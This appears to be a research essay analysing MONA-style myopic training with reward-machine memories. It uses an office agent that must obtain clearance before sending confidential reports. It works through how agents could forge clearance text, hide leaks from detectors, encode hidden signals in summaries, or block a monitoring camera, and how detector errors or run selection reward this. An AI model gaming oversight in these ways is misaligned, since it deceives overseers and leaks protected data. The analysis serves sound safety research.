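If π is a human expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. The agent always compares the expert's choice with the other actions, so the action it picks is at least as good as hers if she takes over afterwards. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, extends this to an agent that chooses this way at every step. Perfect imitation can only match the expert, so MONA has more room than imitation to exceed human performance.

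Both results assume exact values and perfect optimisation. They also concern capability rather than safety, because "optimal" means optimal for the reward the designer wrote down. If that reward has a loophole, ideal foresight will lead the agent to exploit it. MONA's safety depends on the overseer either not foreseeing the ways to exploit the reward or not approving of them.

When the reward comes from a reward machine, the state in these theorems is a state of the product process, which combines the environment state with the machine state. Both the approver and the agent therefore need the machine state.

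### Three ways to give approval a memory

The office machine is in u0 when nothing has been read, u1 when a read is waiting for clearance, and u2 when the agent has clearance. The reward is 1 for a thin report that uses no confidential file, 3 for a full report with clearance, −0.5 for getting clearance, −10 for a leak, and 0 for everything else. The discount factor is 0.9.

The simplest design has the approver read the machine state and score each step with the machine's reward. This prevents leaks, since sending without clearance gets the lowest available score. But a myopic agent in u0 scores 1 for sending and 0 for reading, so it sends the thin report at once. If the job starts with a confidential file already open, the agent is in u1, where asking for clearance scores −0.5 and waiting scores 0, so it waits forever.

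Reading the state therefore enforces prohibitions but gives the agent no reason to make progress. This is fine if the agent gets that reason from elsewhere. Suppose an overseer already rates how useful each step is, and the machine only subtracts 10 from a send in u1. She approves of asking for clearance because she can see where it leads, and the machine supplies the one fact she may have forgotten. This is probably the best place to start for a firm whose rules are mostly prohibitions.

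The approver can also **credit progress through the machine**. Give each machine state a potential Φ(u) and score a step by

reward + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

This is the formula for potential-based shaping, with the shaped reward used as the approval. If the potentials are the optimal values (3 for u2, 2.2 for u1, 1.98 for u0 and 0 for the terminal states), asking for clearance in u1 scores −0.5 + 0.9 × 3 − 2.2 = 0, and sending the thin report scores 1 + 0 − 1.98 = −0.98. The full set of scores is as follows.

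| Machine state | read | clear | send | wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0, nothing read | **0** | −0.198 | −0.98 | −0.198 |
| u1, read, not cleared | −0.22 | **0** | −12.2 | −0.22 |
| u2, read and cleared | −1.02 | −0.3 | **0** | −0.3 |

An agent that looks only at the current row will read, obtain clearance and then send, which is the best policy for this machine. Each step's score measures how far that step falls short of the best one available, so a person reading the log can see where the agent went wrong.

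In MONA's terms, the machine's reward is rᴵ and the change in potential is rᴬ. Subtracting Φ(u) doesn't change the agent's choice, because it lowers every score in a given row by the same amount. Without that term, the foresight approval is exactly the one in the optimality theorem.

Bad potentials can permanently mislead a myopic agent, while they only slow down an ordinary learner. In ordinary shaping, the potentials cancel over an episode. In myopic training they don't, and the agent learns about the future only from them. If they are all zero, the approver is back to reading the machine state, and the agent waits in u1 for ever.

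The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the agent cannot see the machine state and is 90% sure that its clearance came through. If the approver gave 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, sending would have an expected score of 0.9 and asking again 0.1, so the agent would send. With the scores in the table, sending has an expected score of 0.1 × −12.2 = −1.22 and asking again has 0.9 × −0.3 = −0.27, so the agent asks again, as the firm would want.

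An overseer may instead prefer to **reward earlier steps later**. Suppose she gives no credit for a clearance when the agent obtains it, but adds a bonus of 2 to the send that follows, when she can see that the clearance was useful. This works in full-horizon training, because asking for clearance in u1 is then worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4. In myopic training, the bonus counts only toward the send, so asking still scores −0.5, waiting still scores 0, and the agent never asks. The send from u2 now scores 5 instead of 3, but it was already the best action there.

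Late penalties can do more harm than late bonuses. Suppose the overseer discovers a leak only when the agent writes its next log entry, and subtracts 10 from that step's score. The improper send keeps the approval it received at the time, and writing the log entry becomes the agent's lowest-scoring action. Training would teach the agent to leak and stop keeping a log. If the penalty always arrived exactly one step after the leak, whatever the agent did, all actions at that step would lose the same 10 points and the agent would learn nothing from the penalty.

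The overseer could change the score for the earlier step before training begins. This gives credit to the right step, but the approval then depends on what happened after that step, which MONA is meant to avoid.

### Whose foresight?

The scores in the table assume that the agent can trigger any event. If the reviewer is on holiday, the agent has no prospect of clearance, and the potentials should change. The agent's best option in u1 is then to do nothing, so u1 is worth 0. Its best option in u0 is to send the thin report, so u0 is worth 1. Reading now scores 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and sending the thin report scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The rule and the machine are unchanged, but the approver recommends a different first step.

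If the approver forgets to update the potentials, the agent reads the file, gets stuck in u1 and earns nothing, when it could have earned 1. Rough knowledge of the reviewer's availability is often enough to avoid this. Suppose that each request for clearance succeeds with probability p, and a failed request only loses time. Then u1 is worth 2.2p / (0.1 + 0.9p), and reading is the better choice whenever p is above about 9%. The approver only needs to know whether at least one request in eleven succeeds, not the details of the reviewer's calendar.

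Other decisions leave less room for error. In u1, waiting scores higher than asking for clearance if the approver values u1 at more than 2.2 / 0.9 = 2.44, an overestimate of 11%. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 1% is enough. A person who scores steps by feel will often be off by more than that. One remedy is to give every step a small fixed penalty, so that waiting is clearly worse than making progress.

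Leaks are much harder to cause by mistake. For a leak to look better than both waiting and asking, the approver would have to value u1 below −11.1 and u2 below −10.6, but no history from either state can return less than −10. Errors in foresight therefore tend to make this agent idle rather than dishonest, much as Christiano predicted. This is because the penalty for leaking is part of the machine's reward, where a firm should keep it, and does not depend on anyone's estimate of the future.

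Potentials can also come from a person's way of working. Suppose the approver is a cautious clerk. She sends the thin report whenever she can, but if someone has already opened a confidential file, she gets clearance and finishes the job. Under her policy, u0 is worth 1, u1 is worth 2.2 and u2 is worth 3. If we leave out the constant Φ(u), reading in u0 scores 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 and sending scores 1, so the agent reads. Its return is 1.98, while hers would be 1, an improvement that the theorem about experts allows.

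However, the agent can improve only a little on her habits. Suppose instead that she abandons any job in which a confidential file is already open, so that u1 is worth 0 to her. The agent learns to ask for clearance in u1, since that scores 2.2 and waiting scores 0. But in u0 it writes a thin report, as she does, because reading leads to u1, which she values at 0. She could correct her estimate after watching the agent handle u1 well, and the next round of training would then reach the best policy. Her approval would then depend partly on what the agent had achieved.

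If nobody can supply the values, the firm might train a model to produce the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in one of MONA's toy environments, a small grid where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. One classifier estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, another estimated the probability that it was cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent was never observed cheating, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The run had 1,536 training steps, whereas the original experiments had about a million. An agent that has barely learned anything will not have learned to cheat either, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

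To credit progress, the approver needs the next machine state, u′, which she does not know until the step is over. She can wait to see whether the reviewer grants clearance, or she can score the request by its predicted chance of success. Suppose the reviewer grants 80% of requests, and keep the potentials from the table. If she waits, a successful request scores 0 and a failed one scores −0.22, for an average of −0.044. Scoring by the prediction gives every request that average.

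For ordinary requests, scoring what happened and scoring the approver's prediction give the same reward on average. They differ when the agent finds a way to raise its chances of success that the approver did not expect, such as pestering a tired reviewer or faking a clearance. Pestering earns more if the approver scores what happened, but if she scores her prediction, it earns more only if she expects it to help and counts that in its favour. MONA's restriction on observed consequences favours scoring the prediction. The reward machine can still change state according to what happened, so that the approver scores the next step in the correct state.

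### Restraining bolts

The closest precedent for approval that depends on history predates MONA by several years and comes from research on temporal logic. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that belongs to one party and an authority that wants to restrict it. The authority attaches a "bolt", named after the device that restricts droids in *Star Wars*, with its own sensors and its own rules, written in LTLf or LDLf. The bolt translates each rule into an automaton and tracks events. At each step, it sends the agent the current state of each automaton, along with an extra reward when the history satisfies a rule.

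The agent never sees what the bolt's sensors detect. One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can find its way to tables and carry things, but cannot recognise people or remember whom it has served. The bolt can identify guests and estimate their ages, and its rule is that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. With two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute of simulation.

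In another experiment, agents played the video game Breakout and had to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The same bolt worked for an agent that could only move its paddle and for one that could also shoot. This would help a firm that buys agents from several suppliers, because its compliance department could write one bolt for the office rule and attach it to all of them without knowing how they work inside.

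De Giacomo and colleagues also offer a proof that the agent can learn an optimal policy from only its own observations and the automaton states. The proof relies on the assumption that the bolt's other observations are irrelevant to what happens next once we know the agent's state, the automaton states and the action. This assumption does not follow from how automata work, and it is false in their own version of Breakout, where the ball bounces off bricks that only the bolt can see. The agents learned good policies anyway, so the assumption may matter little in practice.

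Suppose the approver in an office knows whether the reviewer is in today and the agent does not. The approver scores reading the file 0 when the reviewer is in and −1 when the reviewer is out, but the agent can only learn the average. It will read the file if the reviewer is in on more than about half of all days, and it will get stuck on the days the reviewer is out. An approver who knows more than the agent should therefore pass on whatever affects the decision, in addition to the machine state.

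The main difference from MONA is the training method. De Giacomo and colleagues used n-step Sarsa with a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away still counted about 90% as much as an immediate one. Their agents were therefore far from myopic and could learn any sequence of actions that satisfied the bolt's sensors. The bolt already included some reward shaping based on the automaton. Replacing that shaping with well-chosen potentials, and the training method with a myopic one, would produce the design that credits progress.

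De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a bolt may still break the rules, both during training and afterwards, and that some rules may be impossible for it to follow. They also chose each experiment's time limit so that training would always find a policy that followed the rules. Their results show that agents can learn from a bolt, but not how reliably they would in a new setting.

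### A missing experiment

A limited arXiv search found no experiment that combines a reward machine with myopic approval of language-model agents. Some recent work is similar in that it scores individual turns of agents that use tools. *ResT* (2025) splits tasks with many tool calls into single turns and rewards each turn by matching it against rules. The aim was to make training more efficient and less noisy, not safer. After this training, Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o by 1.5% on a set of multi-turn tasks. This is some evidence that training on one turn at a time can produce agents that handle longer tasks, at least when good rules for each turn exist.

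*CM2* (2026) gives a judge model a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each turn and requires it to cite evidence for its answers. A reward machine would fit well into this checklist. For every send, one question could be "Has the agent obtained clearance since it last read a confidential file?", and the machine's state would be the evidence.

The experiment would not be hard to run. A language-model agent could do simulated office jobs under myopic training with four kinds of approval: no memory, a machine state that the approver only reads, credit for progress, and credit given later. A fifth group would get full-horizon training on the machine's rewards. The calculations above predict leaks in the group without memory, thin reports and endless waiting where the approver only reads the state, and full reports with clearance where she credits progress. Real agents might behave differently,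 because a language model already knows from its earlier training that people ask for permission and then finish the job. It might therefore ask for clearance even when asking gets it 0.5 less approval. The group with a short horizon and no credit for progress would show how much of the foresight has to come from the approver.

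## What memory does to myopic training

The agent's actions change the reward machine's state, which the approver uses to score the agent's next action. An office agent could therefore earn approval dishonestly by forging a clearance at one step so that the approver accepts its report at the next. Myopic training should remove the incentive for such plans, because it never credits an action with later approval. When the approver has a memory, whether myopic training still removes this incentive depends on how the approver uses that memory.

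### The path test

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to influence. In these graphs, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. One node is the agent's decision, and one or more others are utilities, whose sum U the agent maximises.

Take some variable X. Let X_d be the value X would have under an alternative decision d, and let U(X_d) be the utility if X had that value while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. The agent has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

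E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations take into account what the agent observes before it decides.

An office agent with full-horizon training that has read a file and now asks for clearance gets a return of 2.2. Suppose it asks, with the usual penalty of 0.5, but the machine stays in u1 (read, not cleared), as it would have if the agent had waited. The agent then has to ask again, and its return falls to −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.48. Because the two returns differ, the agent has a control incentive over the next machine state.

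Everitt and colleagues proved that we can identify possible control incentives from the diagram, without doing this calculation for every variable. A diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point forwards, runs from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect a utility, so there is no incentive. They also show that any diagram with such a path has some set of numbers for which the incentive exists.

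A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, whatever the numerical values are. If there is a path, an incentive is possible, but we can't infer its strength from the path alone. The test also depends on the diagram being correct. An agent with no incentive to control a variable may still change it as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues apply this test to MONA. In their diagram, the arrow from action aᵢ leads to sᵢ, the state that the action immediately brings about. They prove that a MONA agent choosing aᵢ has a control incentive over sᵢ and over the immediate reward and foresight approval for that step, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinarily trained agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode.

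The proof traces chains of arrows from the action aᵢ to utilities. Under ordinary training, a chain runs from aᵢ through sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁ and so on to every later reward, and all of those rewards are utilities. Under MONA, later rewards are not part of the objective for aᵢ, so no chain through a later state ends at a utility. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for example by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well.

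### Adding the machine to the graph

Farquhar and colleagues' diagram has no separate memory. We can add one and repeat the test. The results below apply the published criterion, but they are not a published theorem.

Each step in the causal diagram now has a few more arrows. The event detector maps the action and its immediate effects to a set of events. Those events and the current machine state determine the next machine state. Approval has an arrow from everything the approver uses to compute it. The current machine state is fixed before the agent acts, so no path leads from the action to it, and the approver can read it without giving the agent an incentive to influence it.

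| What the approver uses to score a step | Incentive over the detected events? | Incentive over the next machine state? |
|---|---|---|
| current machine state and the proposed action | no | no |
| current machine state and the events detected at this step | yes | no |
| the same, plus the next machine state | yes | yes |
| current machine state, plus a prediction of the next one made in advance | no | no |

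Scoring each step with the machine's own reward belongs in the second row. The next machine state affects only later approval, which myopic training doesn't count. In u1, forging a clearance scores −0.5 and waiting scores 0, so the agent has no reason to forge one for the sake of a later send.

The agent may still have a reason to hide what it is doing at the current step. With the machine's rewards alone, it gains nothing by hiding, because a send that the detector misses scores 0, the same as waiting. But suppose an overseer rates usefulness and the machine only subtracts 10 for an improper send. If the overseer gives the send 3 points, a detected leak scores −7 and an undetected one scores 3. Hiding the leak to get the higher score is reward hacking within a single step, which MONA was not meant to prevent.

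The third row, where approval credits progress, is more worrying. Suppose the reviewer is away, so the approver values u1 at 0 and u2 (read and cleared) at 3. If the detector accepts a forged clearance, the forgery scores −0.5 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.2, while waiting scores 0. A myopic agent will forge the clearance because forging scores higher on that step alone. At the next step the machine is in u2, where sending has the highest score, so the agent sends the report, leaking a file in two steps without planning ahead.

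This doesn't strictly contradict MONA's theorem, which already allows an incentive to influence the situation immediately after the action. But the approver keeps trusting the machine state, so a forged clearance affects the score of every send until the agent reads another file, whereas a flattering but misleading summary might earn too much approval only once.

Scoring the step by a prediction avoids this. An approver who knows the reviewer is away expects any request for clearance to fail and leave the machine in u1. The forgery then scores −0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.5, which is worse than waiting. The agent's remaining incentive is to influence the prediction, so it may benefit from making a request look more likely to succeed than it is.

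Everitt and colleagues propose much the same change for a program that recommends posts. A program rewarded for the number of clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. It works only if the model predicts the original user's behaviour and its predictions don't reflect the effects of earlier posts. Training the model on posts offered one at a time could achieve this. Similarly, an office approver should use honest requests to estimate how often requests succeed, since logs from agents that forge clearances would show a very high success rate.

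### Looking more than one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues also describe training between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. With an M-step horizon, training credits an action with the immediate rewards of M steps, including its own, plus foresight approval at the end of that window. MONA is the case M = 1. Unlike discounting, which reduces rewards gradually with distance, the window counts nearby rewards almost in full and excludes any beyond its end.

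A longer horizon gives the agent a reason to steer even a memory that the approver only reads. At M = 2, the objective includes the next step's approval, which depends on the next machine state. The action can now affect the objective by changing that state.

Suppose the approver scores each step with the office machine's reward and adds no foresight. In the last column, the reviewer is away and the detector accepts forged clearances.

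| Horizon | Nothing read yet | File read, not cleared | File read, reviewer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends the thin report | waits forever | waits forever |
| 2 | sends the thin report | asks for clearance, then sends | forges clearance, then sends |
| 3 | reads, asks for clearance, sends the full report | asks for clearance, then sends | forges clearance, then sends |

With a horizon of three steps, the agent finds the best policy without any foresight from the approver. But the reward machine gives the same reward for requesting clearance as for forging it, so an agent holding an uncleared file learns to do both at the same horizon. No choice of the horizon M would give this firm the honest behaviour without the forgery.

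Farquhar and colleagues point out that when M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the window can still affect an action indirectly, because they influence how the agent will act later in the window. In the office with M = 2, an agent that has read nothing counts the rewards for reading and for the next step. At that next step it will ask for clearance, because its window will then include the send. The agent therefore values reading at 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45, even though it could avoid this penalty by waiting after the read. Farquhar and colleagues expect such effects to be hard to predict but probably more benign than ordinary long-horizon optimisation.

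A longer horizon also doesn't always produce higher returns. They give a three-step example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the attractive second step leads to a very bad outcome. A short-sighted agent can also reach a long reward hack without searching for it, if each step towards it happens to be rewarded. They therefore claim that myopic training removes the incentive to search for such hacks, but they don't claim to prove that it excludes any particular class of them.

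### Blocking the camera

The clearest evidence about horizons comes from Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by first blocking the camera with a box, which lets it push both boxes into the hole and earn twice as much.

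Farquhar and colleagues computed exact optimal behaviour for horizons from one step to the whole episode. They set the foresight approval to the value of each state under a policy that pushes in only one box, and added random noise to represent a less reliable overseer. With noiseless approval, an agent with a one-step horizon did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a horizon at which the agent performed well and didn't cheat.

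Agents that got no foresight approval also needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they cheated less than agents with very noisy approval. A firm with poor estimates of its potentials may therefore do better to leave them out and ask a person to rate progress.

In another version of the game, the boxes were partly transparent and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it cheated. A safe horizon is therefore too short for the easiest hack, and nobody knows in advance how many steps that hack takes. A memory that the agent can falsify makes hacks shorter. In the office, forging a clearance and sending the report takes two steps, so the only safe horizon is one step.

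Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a neural network that had already learned to always block the camera. It unlearned the trick and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a fresh network needed. They show the best of three runs and report that the others looked similar. MONA can therefore remove a hack the agent already uses, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

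### From predicting outcomes to replaying them

A one-step horizon achieves little if the approval already reflects the action's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| | How the overseer scores a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | predicts whether it would help her finish the job herself | the agent is limited to plans she could carry out |
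| 2 | predicts how useful it is if the agent carries on | she may misjudge the step |
| 3 | asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | traders may foresee that a trick will pay without mentioning that it is a trick |
| 4 | finishes the job herself, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward she gets | the agent may nudge her into completing a hack without noticing |
| 5 | lets the agent finish the job in a simulator | the agent learns any hack that works in the simulator |
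| 6 | lets the agent finish the job for real | this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Machine potentials can fall almost anywhere on this scale. If the firm computes them from the written rule by value iteration, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do, they depend only on the machine's own table of states and rewards. The agent's actions can't change them, so they belong near the top. Looking up the potential of the machine state that actually followed, rather than the predicted one, adds one step of real outcome.

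If the firm instead estimates potentials from finished jobs, the estimates depend on who did the jobs. Averaging over experienced clerks' jobs is close to the fourth method, and the averages reflect any shortcuts the clerks took. If the agent did the jobs itself, the approach is close to the sixth method.

To see why, suppose again that the reviewer is away. With potentials that account for this, the agent sends the thin report. Now suppose the firm instead estimates the potentials from the agent's logs, in which the agent always left u1 by forging a clearance. The average return from u1 is then 2.2, and the return from reading first is 1.98. Reading scores 0.9 × 2.2 − 1.98 = 0, the best score available. The approver now encourages the agent to open a confidential file even though the agent can then finish the job only by forging a clearance.

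Credit for the forgery has moved back one step, through the table of potentials instead of a sum of future rewards. If the firm re-estimates the table after each round of training, it has built an actor-critic algorithm. This is a standard form of full-horizon reinforcement learning, which also scores each action by its reward plus the change in estimated value. The training code would still process one step at a time, and someone who checked only the horizon setting would conclude the agent was myopic.

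Farquhar and colleagues observed this kind of failure in the loan task, where a model summarises an application and then decides on it from the summary. They replaced the judgement of the summary with a roll-out, in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the resulting reward served as the summary's approval. Although the training was still myopic and the frozen copy could not learn to cooperate with the agent, the agent soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, because a gloomy summary made the frozen copy more likely to reject.

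A further test helps explain this. It gave a frozen model summaries from agents in training and measured how much better the agents' own decisions were than the frozen model's. The difference was small early in ordinary training, so the agents were mostly exploiting the way any reader reacts to a gloomy summary. It grew later, as the agents found a private code that they could read better than the frozen model could. Freezing the partner prevents this code but not the earlier exploitation.

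A reward machine is also a frozen partner, since it responds to a given event the same way every time and an agent can learn those responses. It is harder to influence than a language model because it responds only to named events, not to tone. But approval that credits the observed next machine state is in effect a one-step roll-out, so the agent will learn whatever produces the right event.

The learned approval that Heath tested in Camera Dropbox also belongs on this scale. For comparison, Heath reports that agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, while agents with exact approval never cheated. These figures come from the original team's released result files, so they confirm the files' contents but are not an independent replication.

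The new runs covered horizons of one and four steps, and none of the agents with learned approval returned to frequent cheating. But the best of them did the intended task 11.9% of the time, and its average return of −0.363 was not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering until time runs out. Most settings also had only one run. It is therefore still unknown whether learned approval stays safe once the agent becomes competent.

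### Is myopic training worth the trouble?

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo as a critic who questioned the value of myopic optimisation in 2020. One objection is a piece of algebra. Take any approval function M(s, a) and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives the Bellman equation with M in place of Q, so full-horizon training on R has the same best policy as myopic training on M. Since every myopic set-up has a long-horizon counterpart of this kind, it is hard to see how myopia alone could make an agent safe.

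The algebra is correct, but no one would write down the twin of a faulty approval function as the reward. Suppose an overseer who likes clearances gives 5 points for each one in u1, and the other scores stay as in the earlier table, where the best action in each machine state scores 0. A myopic agent in u2 still sends the report, because sending scores 0 and reading another file scores −1.02. An agent with full-horizon training on the same scores reads another file, because −1.02 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.48, and keeps reading and clearing files forever.

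The twin avoids this by subtracting 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the score for the second read, which cancels the bonus that follows. To make that subtraction, the firm has to apply the formula to the faulty scores, and it gains nothing over training on them myopically. In practice, the firm chooses between myopic and full-horizon training on scores that contain mistakes, and the myopic agent does not seek out the mistakes.

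The equivalence also assumes that the agent cannot affect how the approver computes the scores. If the agent can falsify the machine state, this assumption fails, and the number of steps the agent looks ahead then matters.

Another objection is that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically. Good foresight approval depends on what will happen later, so an agent may learn to reason about later steps to predict its approval. An agent with long-term aims could also earn the same scores as a myopic one. Farquhar and colleagues concede this. MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides, but a model may have acquired other aims elsewhere in training and pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded.

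*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. This supports the path test only if the diagram shows the agent's own utility. If the agent cares about something other than its score for the current step, the firm's diagram is wrong, and a path through the machine state may exist. No choice of approval can rule this out, so the firm would have to test for it, for instance by giving the agent harmless opportunities to falsify the memory.

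The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be about supervision — 

the overseer has to judge each step before she can see its results. When an agent emails a client, ordinary training can wait for the reply and reward the agent then, but a myopic approver must decide at once whether the email was a good idea. For open-ended work this takes a lot of skill, and an overseer who can predict the agent's later actions in enough detail to judge its plans may also be open to persuasion by what she predicts.

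A reward machine relieves her of part of this work. The value of obtaining clearance follows from the written rule, and the agent can't change a table of potentials by arguing. She still has to judge everything the rule doesn't cover, such as whether the report is any good, and the objection still applies to those judgments.

### Choosing between whole runs

Long-term incentives can also return through the way developers choose which agents to keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise performance, and revealed if the training method would teach that behaviour. Myopic training is meant to hide an incentive that is still present.

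A small test for non-myopic behavior uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays each round against its own choice from the previous round. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next one. With a discount factor of 0, a properly myopic agent should always defect, so cooperation is a sign that training has gone wrong.

Simple learning algorithms passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their settings. This often led to agents that cooperated. Each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, but the selection step compared agents after many rounds, when the cooperators had already benefited from their earlier choices.

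The same could happen in the office. Suppose the approver scores steps with the machine's reward, so that no agent has an incentive to forge clearances. On a day when the reviewer is away, an honest agent sends the thin report and gets a total of 1. An agent that happens to read a file, forge a clearance and send the full report gets 0 − 0.5 + 3 = 2.5. If the firm keeps the agents with the highest totals, it will keep the forgers. Choosing the best of several training runs by their overall results is very common, and it has the same effect in a weaker form.

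Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without population-based training. This is probably because an agent that can't tell which situation it is in has to average over the possible situations. If it tends to repeat itself, it mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so cooperation appears to lead to more reward. This is a reason to show a myopic agent the machine state, so that it can compare actions within the same state.

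One remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so any later benefit from its actions goes to another agent. It worked in simple tests but not in a simulation of content recommendation, so a firm should test it before relying on it.

A more direct option for an office agent is to collect a fixed set of half-finished jobs, each with its correct machine state, and have every candidate agent take just one step in each. The firm then compares the candidates by their average score on those steps. Because a candidate takes only one step in each job, it cannot improve its score by falsifying the memory for a later step.

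## How the memory can be gamed or go wrong

An approver with a memory scores each step according to the reward machine's state, so a wrong state gives wrong scores. The state can be wrong for three reasons, which leave different traces in the logs: the event detector makes an error on its own, the agent has learned to cause the error, or an important event happens where no detector covers it.

### Text that passes for clearance

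So far, the office machine has charged 0.5 whenever the detector reported a clearance, so a forged clearance cost as much as a real one. A firm would more likely charge for the reviewer's time from her timesheet. An agent in u1 (read, not cleared) could then write "cleared by legal" in its own log and pay nothing. If the detector takes this for a clearance and the approver credits progress, the step scores

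0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2.2 = 0.5

Real clearance scores −0.5 + 2.7 − 2.2 = 0. Forging is therefore the best action in u1, even when the reviewer is at her desk and would have said yes. As with the earlier forgery, the agent gets the whole gain on the step where it forges, so myopic training doesn't prevent it.

An agent can gain from forging a clearance even when the detector is hard to fool. A failed attempt scores −0.22, the same as waiting, so text that passes with probability q scores 0.72q − 0.22 on average. This is better than waiting if q is above zero, and better than real clearance if q is above about 31%. The agent might also write "clearance requested" with no intent to forge anything and happen to get credit for a clearance, and training would then reinforce the phrase.

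If approval depends only on the machine state, the same text scores 0, as waiting does, so the agent has no reason to write it. The hack therefore comes from crediting progress. But an agent without progress credit may never ask for clearance, so most firms would want to keep some form of that credit. Scoring the predicted result of a step removes the gain from forging. Taking clearance events only from a system the agent cannot write to, such as the reviewer's own sign-off tool, is better because it also keeps false clearances out of the memory.

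A rise in recorded clearances during training without a rise in the reviewer's hours is a warning sign. The timing of clearances can also help reveal a problem, because a person can't review a payroll file in two seconds.

### Errors that persist

How long an error matters depends on the machine. In the office, a false clearance lasts until the next read, and a false read lasts until the next clearance. Other rules have states with no way out. Suppose the firm suspends an agent for the rest of the job once the detector reports a leak, and the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of steps. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 100-step job is

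1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the detector has a 1% false-alarm rate at each step and a single alarm suspends the agent, most agents that never break the rule would still be suspended by the end of a 100-step job. The firm can test for this by running a scripted agent that always obeys the rule. If its longer jobs end in suspension more often, the detector is at fault. The firm could then require a second, independent check before any permanent change of state. If that check also has a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 1% of 100-step jobs would end in a wrongful suspension.

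Missed events can let violations go unrecorded. If the detector misses 5% of events, it catches every event in a two-event violation about 90% of the time, but in a ten-event violation only about 60% of the time. These figures optimistically assume that errors are independent. A detector that cannot open one type of spreadsheet misses every read of those files, and an agent in training may learn to favour them because reports based on them are never penalized.

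Missing a confidential read is also much worse than reporting one that never happened. If the detector misses a read, the agent may leak the file, and the firm then gets −10 instead of the 2.2 it would get from clearance followed by a full report. A false report leads to a needless review, and the firm gets 0.4 instead of 1. The detector should therefore report a read whenever its probability is above about 5%, rather than the usual 50%. The cut-off for a clearance should be about 94%, because below that probability asking again is better than sending.

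### Tracking probabilities instead of one state

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) found that agents relying on a reward machine can perform much worse when they don't receive the correct event labels.

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong much of the time when it reports a rare event. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The agent's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is there. When it reports coffee, there is only a 65% chance that coffee is there, because the 106 other squares produce so many false reports.

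Like Parac and Ardon, they replace the single machine state with a belief, a probability for each machine state. If bₜ(u) is the probability of state u at step t, the update is

bₜ₊₁(u′) = Σᵤ Σ_L bₜ(u) × P(L) × [δᵤ(u, L) = u′]

Here L ranges over the possible sets of events, P(L) is the probability that exactly those events occurred at this step, and the square bracket is 1 if the machine would move from u to u′ and 0 otherwise. After the coffee report, the belief is about 35% "no coffee yet" and 65% "has coffee". Rewards and potentials become averages over the belief, so the agent gets only part of the credit for an uncertain event.

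In the office, this also reduces the credit for honest behaviour. If the approver believes a reported clearance is real with probability p, an honest clearance scores 0.72p − 0.72. Waiting scores −0.22, so the agent asks for clearance only if p is above about 69%. A firm with a poor detector would therefore discourage its agents from seeking clearance.

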